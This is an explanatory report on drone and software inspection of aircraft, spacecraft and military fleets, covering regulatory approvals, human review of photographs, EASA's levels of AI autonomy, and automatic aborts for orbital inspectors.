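Airlines may want local evidence even when a manufacturer's manual already includes an inspection method. Japan Airlines is testing drones that Le Journal de l'Aviation describes as already part of the manufacturers' manuals, but the airline is still comparing the drones' photographs with its own conventional inspections. This seems sensible, because a manufacturer's test can't show how well the method will suit a particular hangar's lighting and staff. The airline plans to continue with lightning-strike inspections and paint monitoring, working with Japan's transport ministry.

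An approved sensor may also need new evidence once it is mounted on a drone. Donecle has combined its drone with a normally handheld 3D dent sensor from 8tree. Claybrough expects the sensor's existing approvals to shorten the process. Borota is more cautious because the manufacturers approved the sensor for a certain accuracy, which the drone's vibration could reduce. A test on dents of known depth could show fairly cheaply whether the sensor remains accurate enough.

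### How Delta won acceptance

Delta took the operator's route, sending the FAA a data package in autumn 2023 and receiving acceptance in early 2024. Emma Galarza, an engineer in Delta's maintenance division, told Aviation Week that the airline had designed an experiment to compare drone inspections with traditional ones. It collected data across different shifts, technicians and aircraft types, and invited FAA staff to watch. Mainblades, which supplied the drones, made small adjustments after comments from Delta's technicians and inspectors.

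Varying the technicians mattered because the bridge studies found large differences between inspectors using the same method. But neither Aviation Week nor Richardson reports how many defects each method found, so an outsider can't tell how demanding Delta's comparison was.

Richardson says that the FAA office overseeing Delta agreed to the airline's plan for limited use of the method in conditional inspections, which follow unusual events, and that Delta would begin with lightning strikes. Delta added the method to the maintenance manual for its entire mainline fleet.

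Lightning was a good choice for a first use. The reviewers know that lightning has struck the aircraft and are looking for burns, so they should find it easier to stay alert than in a routine inspection, where most aircraft have no damage. For the same reason, success with lightning is only weak evidence of how well reviewers would find a loose fastener nobody expected.

On each flight, Delta's drone takes a fixed number of photographs with a fixed overlap. Maintenance staff look at every photograph, starting while the drone is still in the air. Photographing a narrowbody aircraft takes under 90 minutes and a widebody under two hours, while manual inspections average about 16 hours.

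Those figures compare taking photographs with doing a whole inspection. Richardson's figure, that staff can reach decisions up to 82% faster, is probably a fairer comparison. If it uses the same 16-hour baseline, the new process takes just under three hours at best. That would leave about an hour to finish the review after a widebody flight.

Finishing that quickly probably takes several reviewers. Borota says users need 20 to 30 seconds to review each photograph. At 25 seconds, one person needs 83 minutes for 200 photographs and about five and a half hours for 800. Four people could review 800 in less than 90 minutes, but the airline would still pay for five and a half hours of work. Delta's figures are therefore better evidence of a faster return to service than of a large saving in labour.

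Time savings at different airlines are also hard to compare. CAPA's *Air Europa and Donecle partner to deploy automated aircraft inspection drones* reports that LATAM cut inspections from around eight hours to 40 minutes. That starting figure is half of Delta's, and the notice doesn't explain what either LATAM time includes.

The shorter time on the ground is valuable in itself. When summer storms grounded several of Delta's aircraft, the airline could inspect more of them at once than it could have by hand.

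Flying outdoors required separate permission, which Delta has at specific places on its bases in Atlanta, Detroit and Minneapolis after discussions involving the airport, the city of Atlanta and the Department of Homeland Security. Those discussions concerned the drone's movement in controlled airspace, not how well anyone could judge the photographs. Some authorities also classify hangars without doors as outdoors. Claybrough said about 20 airports worldwide had outdoor authorisation, each decided case by case.

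### Supervising the flight

An inspection drone follows a path that software has planned around the aircraft. Jet Aviation's brochure *AI Drone Inspections* advertises fully automated flight with laser positioning, obstacle detection and a fail-safe design. Laser positioning lets the drone work without GPS, which is often unreliable inside a hangar. The system also locates damage relative to the ribs (frames) and lengthwise strips (stringers) that stiffen the fuselage, so a mechanic can find it later.

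The planned distance from the aircraft, called the standoff distance, is a compromise because a closer drone can photograph smaller damage but has less room for error. Lufthansa Technik's *AI-supported inspection drone in base maintenance* describes a project whose drone flew one metre from the aircraft with automatic collision avoidance and captured damage as small as 5 by 5 mm.

A drone one metre from the aircraft and drifting towards it at half a metre per second would hit it in two seconds. A pilot would have to notice the drift, decide to act and reach the controls in that time, so the drone needs to avoid collisions by itself. A pilot on standby is more useful for slower problems, such as a maintenance platform that someone has moved into the planned path. A safety observer can watch for people walking underneath, which leaves the pilot free to watch the drone.

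The Boeing project in the MIT thesis used both a pilot and a safety operator, so a 90-minute flight took three hours of labour. If a company could show that one person was enough, it would halve that without giving the software any part in judging damage.

Korean Air is instead developing a four-drone system to shorten the flight. By its own figures, the system takes 75% less time than a single drone and can still cover the whole aircraft if one of the four fails. The airline plans to demonstrate it at airports in 2027. Borota thinks this tackles the wrong problem, because reviewing the photographs takes longer than flying. If one person needs five and a half hours for the review, cutting a 90-minute flight to about 23 minutes saves at most 67 minutes. Using several drones makes more sense for an airline with many reviewers, or for inspecting a large aircraft after a lightning strike, where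 Claybrough sees some potential.

### Whether software may remove the easy photographs

Developers want software to shorten the review. Some of Mainblades' customers already use software to look through photographs faster, although Borota describes this as "still a manual review". The company hopes to bring the review time below ten seconds per photograph. In the first phase of Donecle's plan, technicians and software both examine the photographs. Claybrough expects technicians to be better at noticing strange or unexpected damage, and software at finding small cracks and lightning marks. In the second phase, the software would remove the easy photographs, perhaps 500 out of 1,000 for a large aircraft, and technicians would see only the rest.

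The second phase might not save the most time. One person reviewing 1,000 photographs at 25 seconds each needs almost seven hours. Removing half of them saves about three and a half hours. Cutting the time per photograph to ten seconds saves over four hours, and a person still looks at all 1,000.

Ten seconds may be too short for a proper search, however. A technician working that fast will probably look at the software's markings and little else. The unmarked photographs would then get almost no human review, although the airline could truthfully report that a person had looked at each one. An airline speeding up its review should therefore measure how many defects its technicians find at the new pace, especially among those the software missed.

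Singapore's aviation authority has set out a test for software that judges damage. Alan Foo, its director of flight standards, told Aviation Week that nobody had applied to use AI in drone inspections there. An applicant would have to work with a manufacturer and an airline, and show results "similar or better" than an aircraft engineer's. A strict test of equivalence would need hundreds of defects.

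In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposed a different distinction, based on whether people check an AI tool's output. It argued that a tool may need no qualification, meaning a formal demonstration that it is reliable enough for its purpose, if people fully and independently verify its outputs. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The paper is EASA's account of its approach and is not binding.

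Donecle's first phase could avoid qualification under this approach, because a technician examines every photograph. But a technician who sees the software's markings before searching is hardly an independent check, as the mammogram study suggests. Having technicians record their own findings first would fit EASA's wording much better. In the second phase, the software would need to be qualified, because nobody would check the photographs it removed. Requiring qualification at that point seems sensible, since an aircraft could be released with defects the software had missed.

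More sensitive cameras also raise the question of what the signature covers. Donecle is testing a method that heats the aircraft's surface and uses a thermal camera to look for separated layers or water inside composite panels. Borota points out that a general visual inspection doesn't include looking inside the structure, and that an airline might have to ground an aircraft because of something the camera happened to show. Once staff have seen a possible defect, they can't easily certify that they know of no condition that would make the aircraft unairworthy. An airline should therefore settle the limits for hidden damage before it starts collecting such images, but it shouldn't avoid collecting them just because they might reveal a problem.

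### Where the rules stand in late 2026

EASA's 2024 concept paper sorts AI into three levels, which are separate from the five NDE levels described earlier. EASA expects the maintenance rules to need no change for Level 1, where AI assists a person who then signs off the work. At Level 2, where the system makes some decisions under human oversight, a person would still have to sign off the system's work. EASA thinks the present rules may allow Level 2 systems but could limit what they do. Software that removes easy photographs probably belongs at Level 2.

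Level 3, where a system works with little or no human involvement, conflicts with the present rules. EASA explains that it would reverse how release works. Today an aircraft that has had maintenance stays on the ground until a person signs for it. With a Level 3 system, it could stay in service until the system detected a reason to withdraw it. The aircraft would therefore keep flying if the monitoring system failed without warning, whereas the lack of someone to sign today only delays it.

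About a dozen countries are responsible for the design of large aeroplanes, but more than a hundred register aircraft and oversee their maintenance. An airline whose home country has approved its use of automated review might still need another country's agreement to use it on an aircraft registered there.

The new European rules are still in preparation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the document that started the rulemaking, links it to the EU's AI Act. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposal, which sets out general requirements. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply these requirements to individual areas of aviation. EASA's September paper mentions the first proposal but not a second. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which covers Level 3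 for the first time, and accepted comments until 12 August.

The FAA's position is less specific. When Aviation Week asked what a company would have to prove to get AI certified for drone inspections, and when that might happen, the agency referred to its AI roadmap. Delta's John Mathis said the airline would need a lot of discussion with regulators before disclosing any plans for AI.

| Place | Approved or current use of drones | Position on software that judges damage |
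|---|---|---|
| United States | The FAA has authorised Delta and United for conditional inspections | The FAA refers to its AI roadmap |
| Europe | Jet Aviation has Swiss approval for general visual and lightning inspections; KLM and Austrian Airlines also use drones | EASA expects assistance to fit the present rules and Level 3 to need major changes |
| Singapore | ST Engineering Aerospace may carry out drone inspections | Results must be similar to or better than an engineer's; no applications when Aviation Week asked |

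None of these approvals lets software sign off on a photograph without human review. Borota said in 2025 that regulators still required people to look at the photographs, and EASA's later proposals have not removed that requirement.

Claybrough expected AI to be fully qualified to complete task cards, the sheets that tell technicians what to check, around 2028. That date is possible if a technician then signs the card, which could be a Level 2 use, but it looks optimistic because EASA has to finish its rules and someone has to collect enough evidence to qualify the software. Claybrough also expected the main companies to have approval for all aircraft and all tasks by the end of 2025, but in September 2026 Japan Airlines was still in the first phase of its project, with lightning inspections to come later.

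### Looking inside engines

For some engine inspections, people already depend entirely on images. A technician feeds a borescope, a thin probe with a camera at its tip, through a small opening and turns the engine so that the blades pass the camera. Nobody has to prove that the image can replace a close look by eye, since the alternative is to take the engine apart. Borescope inspection suits AI because software can examine the images technicians already collect. EASA seems to see similar potential, since it lists damage detection in images as its example of AI in maintenance.

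GE Aerospace, the engine manufacturer, has a blade inspection tool that analyses images for damage. *Trust in AI in Commercial Aviation Maintenance* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing the company, that the tool cuts inspection time by 50%. The figure comes with no detection or false-call rate.

A technician using a borescope can't feel for the raised edge of a nick the way inspectors at the Canadian overhaul plant do. Software might help by measuring damage consistently, but in doubtful cases a person would still have to decide whether to look again or take the engine apart.

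### What maintenance staff think of AI

Miller and colleagues surveyed maintenance staff online between June 2025 and February 2026 and received 102 complete responses. About a third of the respondents were technicians and another third were managers. Overall, 37% agreed that they trusted AI to assist with maintenance tasks, 42% were neutral and about 21% disagreed.

Several published results look more favourable than this because they include people who answered "somewhat". The table separates those who answered "very" or "extremely".

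| Question | Published result | "Very" or "extremely" only |
|---|---|---|
| Confident that AI can make accurate and timely decisions | 72% | 21% |
| Confident that AI is safe and reliable | 67% | 28% |
| Important to understand how AI makes decisions | 96% | 80% |
| Important to have training on the specific system | 94% | 79% |
| Important to be able to override AI and stay involved | 96% | 89% |

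Whether the respondents seem doubtful or supportive depends on whether "somewhat confident" counts as confidence, but their wish to override AI hardly depends on how the answers are counted. Only 29% would trust an AI agent to decide without their intervention, while 36% would not and the rest were neutral.

The survey asked about AI in maintenance generally, including fault prediction and scheduling, so answers about inspection photographs alone might differ. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random, the true share of maintenance staff who trust AI could be anywhere from about 28% to 47%. None of the answers is evidence of how reliable the software is.

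Trust in AI and willingness to use drones are separate matters. In an anonymous survey of 452 people in US aircraft maintenance, organisational and social factors influenced willingness to adopt small drones more than individual intentions did. Respondents' worries about their own roles played a smaller part. An airline that wants its technicians to accept drones may therefore achieve more through visible support from managers than by trying to persuade people one by one. For software that judges damage, the survey by Miller and colleagues suggests starting with training and a clear right to overrule the software.

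## How far a robot may act alone around a spacecraft

If a drone breaks down in a hangar, it can land, and a technician can inspect whatever its camera missed. But an inspection spacecraft whose thrusters fail keeps drifting at the same speed, possibly towards the object it was sent to photograph. A collision can destroy both spacecraft and scatter debris that threatens others, and sending someone to repair the damage is rarely possible.

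People on the ground may also be too far away to help. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* (2025) gives signal delays of one or two seconds in low Earth orbit, several seconds each way for lunar missions and up to 22 minutes each way for Mars. Light takes only about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so relays and processing must account for much of the lunar delay. Mars missions can also lose contact completely for up to 21 days.

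Whether a delay matters depends on the inspecting spacecraft's distance and speed. A spacecraft 200 m from its target and closing at 10 cm per second would take 33 minutes to reach it, which gives the controller of an Earth-orbit mission plenty of time. At 2 m and 25 cm per second, it would take eight seconds. The controller of a lunar mission would see a problem several seconds late, and the command to correct it would take several more to arrive. The spacecraft therefore has to steer itself over the last few metres, but a person can usually review its photographs later.

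### From approach to retreat

Spacecraft approaching the International Space Station (ISS) stop at a series of hold points, where they wait until someone allows them to continue (Albee, Sternberg and colleagues, 2025, *Architecting Autonomy for Safe Microgravity Free-Flyer Inspection*). There are hold points both outside and inside an imaginary ellipsoid several kilometres wide around the station. Closer in, a 200 m keep-out sphere is the limit for autonomous operations, and people are heavily involved from there on.

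A close inspection of a valuable target could divide the decisions in a similar way:

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | The inspector closes in from kilometres away, using its own sensors to measure the distance | The ground approves the plan; the spacecraft corrects its course |
| Hold point | It stops while people check its sensors, thrusters and radio link | The ground |
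| Keep-out zone | It crosses the boundary | The ground, and the target's crew if it has one |
| Inspection path | It passes a series of viewpoints | The ground chooses the views; the spacecraft steers |
| Automatic abort | It breaks off if it exceeds a limit, such as a speed or a distance from the path | The spacecraft, using limits that people set in advance |
| Retreat | It moves to a safe distance | The spacecraft steers; the ground decides whether to try again |

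The US defence research agency DARPA and Boeing showed in 2007 that a team can gradually remove the pauses for ground approval. In their Orbital Express mission, a servicing spacecraft called ASTRO practised on a client satellite called NextSat. At first, ASTRO paused between scripted commands until the ground sent an "authority to proceed". The team compared the telemetry with simulations and then reduced the pauses. In the last scenario, ASTRO separated from NextSat, came back, flew around it and captured it with a robot arm without waiting for permission. But NextSat was built to take part, so the mission is weaker evidence for approaching a dead, tumbling satellite.

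Keeping every pause for human approval isn't necessarily safer. On the ISS, the software that helps run the robot arms needs frequent approval from its operators to proceed. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* reports that this safeguard has introduced a risk of complacency. A controller who has approved 40 routine steps may not check the 41st carefully. A few pauses, placed before the steps that are hardest to undo, would probably be safer.

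Aborts need careful planning because in orbit even stopping takes thrust. Backing away is safe only if the robot has correctly identified which side of the target it is on and its path is clear. A single emergency manoeuvre won't suit every point on a path around a station, so the software must have a safe escape route ready for each point. According to Mediasat's *Starfish Space readies its first Otter spacecraft for in-orbit satellite servicing* (2026), Otter, a spacecraft from the US company Starfish Space, uses one program to locate the target with cameras and another to plot approach paths and abort options.

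### Paths that miss if the thrust fails

An abort still depends on working thrusters. A passively safe path removes that dependence because the inspector would drift past the target if its thrusters failed. For instance, an inspector can aim to one side of the target during the approach and move in front of it only after slowing down.

Engineers have to calculate the drift over several orbits, because objects in orbit don't drift in straight lines for long. A push of 1 cm per second in the direction of travel puts the inspector in a slightly higher and slower orbit. After one 90-minute orbit, it will be about 160 m behind where it would have been without the push. A path that looks safe for ten minutes can therefore lead back to the target an hour later.

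One solution is to give the inspector a slightly different orbit, so that it loops around the target's line of travel without crossing it. If the thrusters fail, the inspector may drift forwards or backwards, but the loops keep it away from that line until drag and other small forces distort them. The loops must also be wide enough to allow for errors in the inspector's position. To use invented figures, if the target extends 15 m from its centre, the inspector extends 1 m from its own, and the position could be wrong by 10 m, their centres must stay at least 26 m apart.

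Passive safety protects against a thruster failing to fire, but not against one that gets stuck on. It is also hard to maintain during very close inspection. A robot following the curve of a station module from two metres away has to keep steering, because otherwise it would continue in a straight line.

### A simulated tour of a space station

Albee and colleagues, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, ETH Zürich and the University of Michigan, designed their system for this kind of close work. They had in mind the Lunar Gateway, a proposed station in orbit around the Moon that would have no crew for long periods.

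A ground operator specifies a list of inspection points, each with a position and the direction the spacecraft should face. In "linger" mode, the operator also sets an arrival time and a waiting time for each point. In "flyby" mode, the spacecraft passes through each point without stopping. A corridor connects the points, and the operator can set its radius at each one. If the radius is 1 m at one point and 2 m at the next, it is 1.5 m halfway between them.

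The keep-out zones are simple shapes, usually ellipsoids, wrapped around the parts of the station. A position x is outside an ellipsoid centred at x_c if

(x − x_c)ᵀ P (x − x_c) ≥ 1

where P sets the ellipsoid's size and shape. The spacecraft may fly anywhere that is inside the corridor and outside every keep-out zone. This lets it get much closer than a single sphere around the whole station would.

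A planner then chooses the thruster commands. For linger mode, Albee and colleagues recommend minimising a sum over the next few moments:

J = Σ [(x − x_ref)ᵀ Q (x − x_ref) + uᵀ R u]

plus a similar penalty for the final position. Here x is the spacecraft's position, orientation and motion, x_ref is what they should be, and u is the thrust. Increasing Q keeps the spacecraft closer to the planned path, while increasing R saves propellant. The planner carries out the first part of its plan, takes a new position reading and calculates again. This is called model predictive control, because each plan relies on a model of how the spacecraft will respond. It ran more than 80 times a second on a laptop-class processor, well above the five times a second that Albee and colleagues thought necessary. Processors built for space are often much slower.

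The test simulated a flight of about 41 m past seven points near a rough model of the Gateway. The spacecraft had 12 thrusters and stayed about 2 m from the station, in a corridor with a 1 m radius.

| Condition | Average distance from the path | Total thrust used (newton-seconds) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyby, all thrusters working | 2.5 cm | 10.3 | 166 s |
| Linger, all thrusters working | 10 cm | 54.0 | 192 s |
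| Flyby, one thruster failed | 6.5 cm | 18.1 | 172 s |
| Flyby, four thrusters failed | 55 cm | Did not finish | Did not finish |

Lingering took only 26 seconds longer but used five times as much thrust. Albee and colleagues estimate that a 10 kg spacecraft moving at 2 m per second would use about 100 g of propellant each time it stopped and started again. The simulated spacecraft averaged 25 cm per second. With the same type of cold-gas thruster, all its stops together would have used about 110 g, so lingering takes much less propellant when the spacecraft flies slowly.

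With one failed thruster, the spacecraft completed its tour but used 76% more thrust. With four failed thrusters, it veered off and hit the station. In that flight, its average distance from the path was 55 cm, well inside the 1 m corridor, so anyone setting a safety limit should check the largest deviation as well as the average.

The planner still modeled all 12 thrusters as working, so it kept commanding thrust that the spacecraft couldn't produce. An automatic abort at the first large deviation might have saved the spacecraft, but the test didn't include one. Albee and colleagues suggest allowing extra margin for such failures or having the software learn how the damaged spacecraft responds.

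The paper does not claim that the system guarantees safety. Proving that the spacecraft will stay in its corridor would require a limit on how wrong the model can be, and the paper says this may be impractical when nobody knows what will fail. The results also don't cover failures of two or three thrusters, thrusters stuck open or failures partway through a tour. The software received an accurate position throughout, whereas a real inspector would have to estimate its position from sensors, sometimes in poor light. Only the system's movement is autonomous, and it does not examine the images for damage.

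### Columbia and the inspections that followed

The best-known inspection failure in spaceflight involved the space shuttle Columbia and had little to do with robots. In January 2003, about 82 seconds after liftoff, a piece of foam broke away from the shuttle's fuel tank and hit its left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day, but the film was too blurred to show whether the foam had damaged the wing.

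Some engineers wanted military telescopes or satellites to photograph the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. Instead, engineers estimated the damage with a computer model that had been tested on debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam that hit the wing. The model predicted that the foam could have cut through the protective tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the model usually overestimated damage. Managers concluded that the strike did not threaten the flight. On 1 February, as Columbia returned to Earth, hot gas entered the wing through a hole in its leading edge. The shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

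A camera could probably have found a hole of that size. In 1997, an astronaut on Columbia had remotely controlled a small free-flying camera, and Albee and colleagues say this technology was developed partly to inspect shuttles before re-entry. But better cameras would not have helped while managers saw no reason to ask for pictures. Some also believed that nothing could be done about serious damage. The accident investigation board disagreed, and judged that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been challenging but feasible if NASA had learned of the damage early enough.

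When shuttle flights resumed in 2005, NASA made inspection a routine part of each mission. Astronauts used the shuttle's robot arm to scan the wings and nose with cameras and laser sensors on the end of a boom about 15 m long. Before docking with the ISS, the shuttle also turned a slow somersault about 180 m away so the station's crew could photograph its underside. Engineers on the ground examined the images, and mission managers decided what to do.

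On the first of these flights, the photographs showed two strips of filler sticking out between the tiles, and an astronaut went outside and removed them. In 2007, photographs showed a gouge in the belly of the shuttle Endeavour. The crew used the robot arm and its boom to measure the gouge's depth, and engineers ran tests and calculated how hot the structure beneath would get. Managers weighed these results against the risks of a spacewalk and decided that a repair was unnecessary. Endeavour landed safely.

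NASA also made sure it could act if an inspection found serious damage. Most later crews could have taken shelter on the ISS. The 2009 flight to the Hubble Space Telescope could not reach the station, so NASA kept another shuttle ready to launch.

### Two inspectors of dead spacecraft

ADRAS-J, built by the Japanese company Astroscale, was launched in February 2024 to inspect an H-IIA rocket stage that had been in orbit since 2009. The stage could neither report its position nor control its orientation. ADRAS-J flew around it at about 50 m and later came within about 15 m. It twice detected a problem with its attitude control and moved away by itself, once during its first attempt to fly around the stage and again after the 15 m approach. Two aborts are too few to measure reliability, but they did test the automatic abort in orbit, near a real object.

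Astroscale's engineers used the images to check the part of the stage that a later spacecraft, ADRAS-J2, would grip. As of late 2026, ADRAS-J2 is due to launch in Japan's 2027 fiscal year, then capture the stage and take it out of orbit, according to sorae's *アストロスケール、宇宙ごみ除去ミッション「ADRAS-J2」を欧州ロケット「Spectrum」で打ち上げへ* (2026). Aviation Week's *Astroscale Selects Isar Aerospace To Launch Japanese Debris Mission* reports that the German company Isar Aerospace will launch it.

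NASA meant its SSPICY mission to give the inspector more freedom but keep it further away. The agency agreed to pay Starfish Space $15 million over three years to inspect defunct US satellites whose owners had consented, according to NASA's *Getting SSPICY*. The Otter spacecraft launched on 1 October 2026. From early 2027, it was to approach up to four dead objects, steering itself to within hundreds of yards of each with minimal input from the ground, NASA wrote a week after the launch. The Vanguard USA's *NASA SSPICY mission to inspect up to four dead U.S. objects* reported that Otter's software would make the approach and abort decisions. The spacecraft would also collect data on each object's spin and surface, which would go to NASA and the military, according to Mediasat.

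Otter never reached a target. About a month after launch, while Starfish was still checking the spacecraft's systems, a fault in the system protecting its electronics automatically switched off the radio, and controllers could not restore contact. The Russian site ixbt.com reported this in *Миссия по очистке орбиты от мусора провалилась через месяц после запуска* (2026), and added that Starfish planned to complete the contract with other spacecraft and was already correcting the software on the affected boards. A smaller prototype, Otter Pup 2, has shown it can manoeuvre 40 m from a target.

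SSPICY has therefore provided no evidence for or against autonomous inspection. The fault shows, however, that an automatic safety function can cut people off from the spacecraft they are supposed to supervise. One remedy would be an independent timer that switches the radio back on if no command arrives for a day. Checking Otter far from its first target was also worthwhile, because it had nothing nearby to hit when it stopped transmitting.

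### How space roboticists choose

Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space robotics professionals, each from a different company, in November 2023 for *Robot, Take the Joystick*, a Colorado School of Mines study. The interviewees agreed that robots need autonomy when communication delays are long, fleets are large or decisions must be made within seconds. Spacecraft have limited computing power, which is a reason to leave complex decisions to people. Several interviewees planned to give new robots little autonomy at first and increase it as they collected data in orbit.

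Some of them trusted human operators less than the software. One worried that an operator would take over in a crisis and burn all the propellant. Another said their company let people abort an operation to build trust, even though an abort at the wrong moment could increase the risk. Near a station, a person on the loop can safely step in only if the software has already calculated an escape path from the spacecraft's current position. An abort button should put the spacecraft on that path instead of simply cutting the thrust.

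The interviewees disagreed about whether autonomy saves money. One described it as "spending $100 to save a nickel" and said that very expensive missions come under pressure to limit it to what is strictly necessary, because developing it can push them over budget and behind schedule. Others expected it to save money on later missions. Both views can be right, since a company that builds dozens of similar spacecraft can spread the development cost across them, while a one-off mission has to bear all of it.

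The five interviewees can't represent the whole industry. Most were managers or executives, and only one had worked as a spacecraft operator. The interviews are useful for identifying reasons that engineers might leave out of a formal safety case, such as giving astronauts something to do, but not for estimating how common those reasons are.

### Crewed, costly and expendable spacecraft

Around a crewed station, a collision can kill people, so it makes sense to keep the hold points and give the crew a say before an inspection robot enters the keep-out zone. The robot still needs automatic aborts, because astronauts can't react to every fault in eight seconds either. The standard can be much lower inside the station. Astrobee, a small robot that flies around the ISS cabin, can bump into things without serious harm, so engineers can use it to test software before anyone trusts that software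 outside.

Keeping the inspecting spacecraft at a distance is often the cheapest way to protect a costly uncrewed satellite, such as the $500 million one in the earlier example. An inspector 200 m away can see the same detail as one 50 m away if its telescope is about four times as large and it can point steadily enough. An owner should therefore ask whether a close inspection is necessary before paying for software to make it safer.

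The acceptable risk of a visit should depend on what the satellite would be worth without it. Mediasat reports that an attempt to rescue NASA's Swift observatory failed and that the observatory will burn up within months. A collision during another rescue attempt would do much less harm than a collision with a healthy observatory, so NASA could reasonably accept more risk.

Dead satellites and rocket stages have little value, so they are good targets for testing autonomous movement. Passive safety is still worth having, because a collision could create debris and the inspector's owner would lose its spacecraft.

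### When a spacecraft would have to judge damage

None of this requires the spacecraft to judge what it sees. It would have to do so only if the damage could become dangerous before people on Earth were able to respond, that is, if

time available < 2d + D/R + review time

where d is the one-way signal delay, D is the amount of image data and R is the rate at which the spacecraft can send it.

An inspection that produces 600 photographs of 5 megabytes each generates 24 gigabits of data. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* gives data rates of 600 megabits per second for the ISS, 2 megabits per second for the Perseverance rover on Mars through a relay satellite, and at most 7.2 kilobits per second for the Voyager probes in deep space. At these rates, sending the photographs would take 40 seconds from the ISS, a little over three hours from Mars (longer in practice, since the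 relay is available only for limited periods) and about 39 days from a Voyager. If people took four hours to review the photographs, they could respond to damage at Mars in about eight hours, of which the signal delay accounts for only 44 minutes.

Most cracks and surface damage would allow far more than eight hours. A leak might not, and damage found just before a spacecraft enters an atmosphere would not, although inspecting the heat shield several days earlier would avoid that problem. A long blackout is harder to plan around. A crew on board could judge the images, so the need for the robot to act alone is greatest on a distant spacecraft or station with nobody aboard.

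Even there, software can help without clearing anything. It could send the 20 most suspicious photographs first, which would take about seven minutes from Mars at the same rate, and keep the rest until people asked for them or had time to look. If it deleted the rest to save memory, it would be clearing them automatically.

NASA's Curiosity rover picks its own scientific targets on Mars with a success rate above 93%, but a poor choice wastes only some time and loses a few measurements. Software that judges damage should probably start with actions that people can reverse. The ISS automatically closes ventilation valves in a fire to stop contaminated air from spreading, and the crew can reopen them. Nobody can reverse a decision to re-enter with a damaged heat shield, so people would need much stronger evidence that software is reliable before letting it make that decision.

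## Who judges damage on military aircraft and ships

Civil rules keep a damaged airliner out of passenger service, but a military commander can sometimes decide to fly a damaged aircraft, because in a war leaving it where it is may be more dangerous. Military inspection therefore leads to separate judgements about how dangerous the damage is and whether the mission justifies the danger.

### Engineers assess, commanders accept

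The armed forces largely regulate the airworthiness of their own aircraft. In the US Air Force, an airworthiness authority sets the standards, and manuals called technical orders give the damage limits for each type of aircraft. A mechanic who finds damage over a limit enters a red X in the aircraft's records, which grounds it until an authorised person clears the entry. If the technical order contains no suitable repair, the case goes to engineers. Engineers at the depot, which does the heaviest maintenance, may have the authority to settle it. If they don't, it goes to the program office that manages that type of aircraft.

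A commander can't declare a cracked part sound, but can authorise a single flight to a better-equipped base, normally on engineers' advice and with restrictions such as carrying no cargo. The rules for ships are similar. The Naval Sea Systems Command holds technical authority over US Navy ships, and a ship that can't meet one of the command's standards needs an approved "departure from specification", which records the defect and any limits on how the ship may operate. Commanders then decide whether the ship is fit for the task within those limits.

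Automatic clearance could undermine this division, because a commander can accept only a risk that somebody has reported. In the earlier example, a false call cost $20,000 and a miss $1 million, so the software reported anything with more than a 2% chance of being a defect. If a crisis raised the cost of grounding an aircraft needlessly to $200,000, the same formula would give a threshold of about 17%, and the software would not report a location with a 10% chance of a crack. The aircraft would fly with that risk although no commander had accepted it. It would be safer to keep the threshold low in wartime and let commanders and engineers decide which findings can wait.

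### What a day of delay costs

When an airliner is grounded, the airline loses revenue but can often lease a replacement. Air forces cannot lease bombers, and how much a grounded bomber matters depends on whether a war starts while it is out of service. Each grounding also matters more when fewer aircraft are available. If only ten aircraft in a fleet of 20 can fly, grounding one more removes a tenth of the available force.

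In fiscal year 2024, each of the US Air Force's three bomber fleets was able to carry out missions less than half the time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Mission Capability Rates Reach Lowest Levels in Years*. The rate was just under 68% for the KC-135 tanker and 62% for the newer KC-46. Historically, the Air Force has considered rates of 75% to 80% acceptable.

Late depot work is part of the problem. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Air Force's three depots in *Air Force Readiness* (2026). The share of aircraft that left later than the date set before they arrived rose from 31% in fiscal year 2019 to 73% in 2024. Over the five years to 2024, 46% of KC-46s were late, by a median of eight days, while 83% of the much older C-5 transports were late, by a median of 376 days.

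The Air Force mainly reports delays against revised target dates, which makes its record look better. Depots can revise the date when they discover extra work, even up to 15 days after finishing the aircraft. Only 34% of aircraft were late against the revised dates in 2024. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Unplanned Depot Repairs on the Rise, but USAF Metric Undercounts Delays* describes an F-15 that the Air Force did not count as delayed, although it spent three years at the Warner Robins depot in Georgia instead of the planned 151 days.

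Much of the extra work comes from damage that nobody knew about when the aircraft arrived, such as corrosion and stress cracks. A better inspection on arrival could help the depot order parts sooner, at least for external damage. But each new finding may need an engineer's approval, and GAO found that Warner Robins had filled less than 90% of its mechanical engineering positions in every year from 2020 to 2025. More sensitive inspection could therefore lengthen the queue for engineers, as it could at the engine plant's review board.

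Faster photography alone would hardly shorten the longest delays. If a robot saved two days when a C-5 arrived and two more when it left (hypothetical figures), that would be about 1% of the median delay. Any reduction would also be hard to attribute to robots, because the Air Force's system for recording the causes of delays has no category for unplanned work.

### Drone trials on the C-17 and C-5

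Boeing and the drone company Near Earth Autonomy first tried their self-flying drone and damage-detection software on C-17s at Joint Base Pearl Harbor-Hickam in Hawaii. Scott Belanger, the Boeing executive who presented the work, said the companies wanted to inform the human inspection, not replace it.

Belanger also said that the system had found "up to 76%, 78%" of damage in testing, compared with 50% for people alone, C4ISRNet (2023) reported. The 50% is believable, given how poorly inspectors did in the Air Force's crack study in the 1970s. But Belanger's figures came without the number or size of the defects, or any explanation of how the testers knew what damage was there. "Up to" also suggests that some results were lower.

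A year later Belanger gave a different kind of figure, saying that the programme had collected more than 4,000 images in 2023 and achieved a "93 percent true positive detection rate". According to Aviation Today (2024), this means that in 93% of cases a technician confirmed the corrosion the software had identified. The figure is therefore the share of the software's reports that were correct, and it leaves out any corrosion the software missed. If the software makes 100 reports and 93 are correct, it has found 78% of the corrosion on an aircraft with 120 corroded spots, but 10% on one with 930.

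The time savings vary widely too, partly because they measure different things.

| Inspection | Without drones | With drones |
|---|---|---|
| C-17 before a flight, Hawaii | Up to 4 hours | 30 minutes |
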